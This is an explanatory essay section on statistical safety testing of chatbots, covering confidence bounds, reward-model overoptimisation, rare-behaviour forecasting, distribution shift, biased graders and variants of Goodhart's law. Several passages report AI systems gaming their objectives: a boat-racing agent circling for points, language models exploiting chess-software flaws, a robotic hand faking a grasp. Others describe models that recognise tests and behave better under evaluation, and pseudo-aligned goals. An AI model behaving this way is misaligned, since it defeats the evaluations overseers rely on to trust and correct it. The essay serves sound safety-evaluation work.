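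Developers could get a guarantee about harm by having people label the candidate's responses to the test prompts. The developers could still train with the cost model, since the safety test's guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose its candidate. A few thousand labels would be enough for a 1% limit. The guarantee would then cover harm as the labellers judge it, which is imperfect but much closer to what the developers care about.

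Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to compare responses, which provides some evidence that doesn't rely on the cost model. On 83 prompts from Safe RLHF's public code, it preferred HC-RLHF's version of Llama3.2-3B 23 times (27.7%) and Safe RLHF's 14 times (16.9%), and called the rest ties. If the two chatbots were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. On 100 other prompts, it judged HC-RLHF less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF less harmful 29 times, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The results for Qwen2.5-3B also favor HC-RLHF, so HC-RLHF was probably somewhat safer, but the comparisons are too small to show by how much.

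According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a more recent method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average, which addresses cases where a few very harmful responses are hidden among many safe ones. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the chatbot generates a response, without changing its weights. Neither method would correct a cost model that gives harmful answers a low score.

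### Reward-model overoptimisation

A chatbot that exploits mistakes in a learned score can get worse as its score improves, a problem called *reward-model overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it rank pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" models on the rankings. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

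One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves the output from the original model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, they used

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

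R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. At twice that distance, the model is no better than before optimisation, even though its proxy score is much higher. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the last d.

Gao and colleagues distinguish random error in the proxy from systematic error. If each proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, the optimizer's curse applies and only part of the apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises with the proxy score. For example, if the true scores and the noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.5, two thirds of the apparent gain is real. This is the same weight that the Bayesian correction would give to an observation.

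Since the gold score eventually fell, the proxies must have had some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimisation produced responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and the optimiser would then produce answers far too long to be useful.

When a constraint limits harm, random error in measuring that harm can let a model that violates the constraint pass. Systematic error can be worse, because true harm may increase while measured harm falls.

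A shortage of data contributes to both kinds of error. When Gao and colleagues trained proxies on more comparisons, gold scores rose and the gap between gold and proxy scores shrank. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many improved it substantially, so the proxies were limited by the number of distinct comparisons rather than the amount of training.

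Retraining the proxy on new comparisons of the chatbot's latest responses should also help, because the proxy then learns about the kinds of responses that optimisation produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining reduces the fall at large distances but doesn't recover the gains lost to random error.

### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The dataset contains M comparisons, so it covers at most 2M different responses. The data tell a chatbot nothing about any other response, so at best it can choose the highest-reward response among those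 that appear in the data and suit the prompt. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the average gain is at most

σ√( 2 ln(1 + 2pM) ).

Separately, a chatbot that stays within a KL divergence of K from the original can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, so a developer with M comparisons should let K grow roughly in line with ln(pM). Optimising harder than that can't help and risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

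Because of the logarithm, the limit on the gain rises slowly as data is added. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, an increase of 37% for 500 times the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

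These peaks are somewhat optimistic because the researchers found each one by looking at the gold scores. Developers don't have a gold model, so they would have to decide when to stop without those scores.

The theory also shows that optimisation doesn't have to exploit random error. For part of the proof, Aouad and colleagues score each response by its expected true reward given the data. This pulls poorly supported scores towards the average, so no choice of responses can make the average score exceed the average true reward. Ordinary reward models don't reliably make this adjustment. The correction works only if the assumptions about rewards are right, much as Smith and Winkler's correction depends on the prior belief.

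### Errors that more data won't fix

Some errors in a learned reward remain no matter how many comparisons people make. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows this with simulated preferences. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but the learner received slightly wrong descriptions of the options being compared. More comparisons reduced the statistical error in the learned reward but didn't remove the effect of the wrong descriptions.

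*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of a true part and a spurious part:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that a response is truly acceptable and s is a feature that people happened to reward in the training data, such as a confident tone. (This α is a weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the one in Gao and colleagues' curve.) With α = 0.7, a change that lowers q by 0.2 but raises s by 0.9 still raises the reward by 0.13. The paper gives an example in which RLHF makes acceptable responses less common, although the reward predicted acceptability well in the training data.

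Splitting the data doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which is about choosing treatments rather than training chatbots, constructs a case with unlimited data. A predictive model is very accurate on average over past treatments but badly wrong in a small region. The optimiser chooses a treatment from that region because its predicted outcome is so good, but its real benefit is zero. The error comes from the model's form, so a model of the same form fitted to the other half of the data would make the same mistake.

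For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a cost model that is accurate on ordinary responses but wrong about an unusual kind of response that training then makes common. High accuracy on the original preference data is therefore weak evidence about the final chatbot's responses.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

Even with perfect labels, a test of a few thousand prompts can't measure behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses. A chatbot that violates a constraint at that rate has a 97% chance of showing no violations on 3,000 prompts, but it would produce about ten a day if it answered a million prompts daily. That rate is well within a 1% limit, but for severe harms developers may want a limit of one in a million, and supporting that would take about three million prompts without a violation.

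*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur on realistic prompts, is also less precise for rarer behaviours.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how a model will behave on many more prompts than they test. They get more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, in which case a single response would almost certainly not show the behaviour.

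The forecast depends on the riskiest prompts. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 prompts, these ten make up the riskiest 1%, and the extended line predicts the risk of a prompt so extreme that only one in 100,000 is as bad.

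They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful instructions but is less realistic. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. For a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores, it was about 250.

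The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, since they could lead developers to release a model that is riskier than they think. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to which prompts are sampled, because the line depends on only ten of them. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Developers can use such a forecast to identify a danger that the test didn't show, but it isn't an upper confidence bound and can't replace one in a safety test.

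Many prompts that are each unlikely to produce a harmful response can together make one likely. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the highest elicitation probability.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of estimating the chance of a harmful response to one particular prompt. If that chance is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The paper's method samples from altered versions of the model that produce harmful responses more often, and corrects for the alteration with importance sampling. The paper reports that 500 samples are then enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But developers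 can infer little about other prompts from a precise estimate for one, so they still need a large and representative sample of prompts.

### Reporting a safety rate

AI companies often report safety rates in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. A percentage alone doesn't show whether there is enough data to conclude that a model meets a limit. For example, 5 harmful responses out of 204 and 49 out of 2,000 both give 2.45%, the rate Dai and colleagues reported. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 5.1% for the smaller sample and 3.1% for the larger one. Under a 4% limit, only the larger sample would justify a pass.

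Readers therefore need the number of prompts as well as the rate, preferably with an interval that allows for related prompts. They also need to know whether the developers used the same prompts to choose the released checkpoint. Finally, they need to know whether people or a model judged the responses, because the interval doesn't account for the judge's systematic errors.

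## How to tell sampling error from other causes of false alignment

A confidence interval accounts for random error in the sample, but a model can also look aligned for reasons that have little to do with chance. The prompts may change after release, the constraint may leave out something important, or the grader may miss some of the harm. The model may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training, or it may behave better when it recognises a test. A reported result such as "0.7%, limit 1%" looks the same in all these cases.

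Two questions help to separate them. Would a fresh, untouched sample from the same distribution reveal the violation? And would more data of the same kind cure it, meaning data from the same source, with the same grader and under the same test conditions? For sampling error, both answers are yes. If the best of ten chatbots was merely lucky, new prompts will expose its true violation rate, and a larger dataset would have left less luck to select. (An optimiser that goes right up to an estimated limit still overshoots it about half the time, but by less and less as the data grow.)

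The fresh sample has to be large enough, since 300 new prompts would again miss a chatbot with a 2% rate about 15% of the time. More data also won't fix every violation that a fresh sample reveals. In the hiring example, a fresh sample reveals the gap left by least squares, but more data don't close it because predictions with the gap have a lower squared error.

### Prompts that change after release

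Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 4% of questions about drug doses and to 0.5% of all other prompts. Dose questions make up 10% of the test distribution, so the true violation rate is 0.85%, within the 1% limit. Then a pharmacy chain adopts the chatbot, and the share of dose questions rises to 30%. The violation rate is now 1.55%, although the model hasn't changed. The developers' result was correct for the distribution they sampled, so testing a million more prompts from it would not have revealed the problem.

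*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical classifier that predicts income, trained on 2014 data from US states and reused on 2018 data. Changes in the population between those years could make it less accurate and less fair. A system can also cause the shift itself, as when a recommendation system's suggestions change its users' behaviour (Maier, Maier and David, *Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025).

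Developers can protect against a shift if they can describe it in advance. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extended Seldonian algorithms to cases where groups make up a different share of the population after deployment. The user supplies the new shares, or a range for each, and the safety test bounds the candidate's unfairness in the new population (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). In the chatbot example, the test would give dose questions a weight of 30%. If the developers knew only that the share would be between 10% and 30%, they would have to assume 30%.

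Giguere et al. tested this on data about university entrance exams and students' later success. Unlike models trained with existing methods, theirs avoided unfair bias when the groups' shares changed. But a guarantee about changing shares doesn't cover a new kind of dose question that the chatbot handles worse.

### A constraint that leaves something out

Under a cap on harmful responses, each response is judged separately. A user could split a dangerous request into five questions with harmless answers and then combine the answers. The chatbot might still satisfy the constraint on every possible sample, because g(θ) is below 0. In that case there is no violation to find, because g doesn't measure the harm from the combined answers.

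The same thing happens with objectives. Maier and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for reaching checkpoints in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards, instead of finishing the race. It would have scored just as well in any number of further races, so its high score wasn't due to chance. They also cite language models that were told to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the game's software once a legal win looked out of reach.

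More data can help indirectly if people read the transcripts and notice a harm that nobody had thought of, but the estimate ĝ won't reflect that harm until someone rewrites the constraint to include it.

### A grader that misses harm

Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 1.6%, but the AI model that grades its responses recognises only half of the harmful ones. The measured rate will be about 0.8%. With 30,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.89%, so the chatbot would pass. Grading more responses with the same model would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on about 0.8%.

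People can be misled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their own experiments couldn't capture errors like this because they treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

When labels are biased, a model can also violate the constraint no matter how much training data it gets. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, studied a simplified setting in which each label is the sum of a correct value, a systematic bias and random noise. The correct values have some desired property, such as that predicted survival falls as a patient's cancer stage rises. Overman and colleagues showed that a network large enough to fit the bias will break the property, however much data it gets. A smaller network that can represent the correct values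 but not the bias doesn't have this problem. In simulations, the problem appeared even when the bias affected only a small fraction of the labels. The proof assumes that the network is a simple kind with random, fixed weights in its hidden layer and that the bias is more complicated than the correct values, so the result may not hold in other cases.

Developers can check a grader by having people review a random sample of the responses it passed. In the example, about 0.8% of the passed responses are harmful, so a sample of 300 would include at least one harmful response about 91% of the time, though the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

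### A different goal that fits the training data

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider trained models that search for actions that serve some goal. They call such a model *pseudo-aligned* if its goal agrees with the training objective on past training data but not reliably on future data. This can happen because training rewards good results, and several goals may produce the same results.

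Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. It still navigates well, unlike a model that becomes less competent in unfamiliar conditions.

If every door in the training distribution is red, a fresh sample from it can't reveal the wrong goal, and training on more mazes can't correct it. Suppose instead that one maze in a thousand has a blue door. A training set of 300 mazes would contain no blue door 74% of the time, compared with 5% for a set of 3,000. If the agent learned the wrong goal from the smaller set, sampling error might be part of the cause. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers both situations. To tell them apart, developers need to know what the distribution contains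 as well as what is in their sample.

The maze is a thought experiment, but image classifiers make a similar mistake even though they have no goals. Maier and colleagues describe a classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

### The two questions applied

A model can also pass because it recognises a test and refuses a dangerous request that it would answer for a real user. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports internal signals that distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' explicit mentions of being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

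| Cause | Would a fresh sample from the same distribution reveal the violation? | Would more data of the same kind cure it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, including the selection effect | Yes | Yes, apart from ever smaller overshoots when the constraint binds | New prompts |
| Prompts that change after release | No | No | Prompts from actual use |
| Constraint that omits a harm | No | No | People looking for harms that g doesn't count |
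| Biased grader | No | No | A better grader for the same responses |
| Pseudo-alignment | No | No | Situations in which the two goals lead to different actions |
| Test recognition | No | No | Behaviour in real use, or tests that the model can't distinguish from it |

A clean result on a large fresh sample therefore rules out sampling error but none of the other causes.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

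Goodhart's law is often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the real goal. Here the goal is a low g(θ), and the proxy is a low ĝ(θ, D). The law covers only failures that optimisation causes, so it doesn't apply to a model that passes by chance and wasn't chosen for its score.

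The selection effect is closest to the *regressional* variant of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this variant can't be avoided with an inexact measure. That is true on any one dataset, but developers can reduce sampling noise with more data and check the result on a fresh, independent sample. Neither helps if the noise is a fixed error in the measure, such as a grader consistently underrating harm in one chatbot's responses because they are polite. Knowing that a failure is regressional is therefore not enough to tell whether fresh data would reveal it.

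*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, much as Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. The damage depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the true values of the top-scoring options can fall as their scores rise. Sampling error in a violation rate is rarely extreme, because an average over hundreds of independent prompts seldom lies many standard errors from the true rate, but errors in a learned score may be extreme more often.

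In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the proxy no longer follows the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. They list too few observations as one possible reason, so a small dataset can also cause this variant, as with the cost model trained on too few dangerous answers about drug doses.

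The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to measure, like a teacher who alters test scores. Developers do this if they add a rule that makes their chatbot refuse exactly the six test prompts it failed. Testing the chatbot on new prompts would quickly reveal the problem.

In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. Test recognition would be an example if a model used it to hide harmful behaviour. Gao and colleagues didn't expect this variant in their 2022 experiments because they thought their models weren't capable enough, but they warned that their scaling laws might break down for more capable models.

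### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Maier and colleagues use a standard division from learning theory to explain why training doesn't produce the best possible model. With every loss measured on the true distribution,

loss of the trained model − lowest possible loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

*Approximation error* arises because the chosen type of model can't represent the best solution. *Estimation error* arises because training uses a dataset instead of the true distribution. *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the model that fits the dataset best.

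Suppose the loss is the rate of harmful responses. The best conceivable chatbot has a rate of 0.3%, and the best one with the chosen architecture has a rate of 0.5%. The version that does best on the training data has a true rate of 1.2%, but training stops at a version with a rate of 1.4%. The approximation error is then 0.2 percentage points, the estimation error 0.7 and the optimisation error 0.2. A larger model could reduce the approximation error, and longer training could reduce the optimisation error. A fresh sample would show the harm caused by these two errors, but more data generally wouldn't remove it.

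Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. A model whose training stops early may do better on the true distribution than the model that fits the data best. If training had stopped at a version with a true rate of 1.0%, the optimisation error would be −0.2 points.

Sampling error is only one kind of estimation error. Maier and colleagues also count biased and non-independent data as sources, and collecting more such data may not reduce the error.

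Estimation error also doesn't measure how misleading a score is. The ten chatbots all had a true violation rate of 2%, so choosing any one of them adds no estimation error. Yet the lowest observed rate among them averages 0.87%, and the chatbot with that rate will usually pass a 1% limit. A false pass depends on the difference between one model's true and estimated rates, whereas estimation error is the difference in true performance between two models.

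Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI, based on these errors and the difficulty of specifying human goals. Developers can't write down their full goal, so they can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to make things worse. This argument is strongest for constraints that omit something important. It is much weaker for sampling error under a stated constraint, because a fresh sample can show whether the chosen model complies, and a model doesn't have to be optimal to satisfy the constraint.

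### When selection and shift both contribute

Suppose ten candidate chatbots each give harmful responses to 6% of dose questions and 1% of other prompts. Dose questions make up 10% of the test distribution, so every candidate has a true violation rate of 1.5%. The developers test each candidate on a separate set of 300 prompts and release the one with the fewest violations. That chatbot has two violations, a rate of 0.67%, which is typical for the best of ten.

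After release, dose questions make up 30% of prompts. Reviewers check 3,000 real conversations and find 75 harmful responses, a rate of 2.5%. The developers might blame the whole increase of 1.83 percentage points on the change in prompts, because that change is easy to see.

To check, they draw 3,000 fresh prompts from the original distribution and have the same people grade the responses. Suppose they find 45 violations, or 1.5%.

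| Data | Share of dose questions | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to choose the model | 10% | 2 of 300 | 0.67% |
| Fresh prompts from the same distribution | 10% | 45 of 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Real conversations | 30% | 75 of 3,000 | 2.5% |

The first two rates differ by 0.83 points. Both rows use the same distribution and model, so this part of the gap comes from selecting the model for a lucky score. The remaining 1.0 point comes from the change in prompts. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.4 to 1.3 points for the lucky score and 0.3 to 1.7 points for the change in prompts, so both causes clearly contributed.

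A fresh sample of 300 would have been too small. The chatbot would have shown three or fewer violations about 34% of the time, and the developers might then have concluded that it had complied until the prompts changed.

They can also check whether the larger share of dose questions explains the whole shift. Suppose that in the fresh sample, 18 of the 300 dose questions and 27 of the 2,700 other prompts led to violations, or 6% and 1%. When dose questions make up 30% of prompts, the expected overall rate is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.5%, the same as in real use. If the rate in real use had been 4%, something else would have had to change as well. Users might have been asking harder questions, or the chatbot might have behaved worse outside a test.

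The two causes need different remedies. A safety test on 3,000 fresh prompts allows at most 20 violations, so it would almost certainly have stopped this chatbot before release. But the chatbot in the earlier pharmacy example had a true rate of 0.85% on the test distribution, so its measured rate would have been within the limit on most fresh samples. Its developers could have caught that problem before release only by anticipating the change in prompts.
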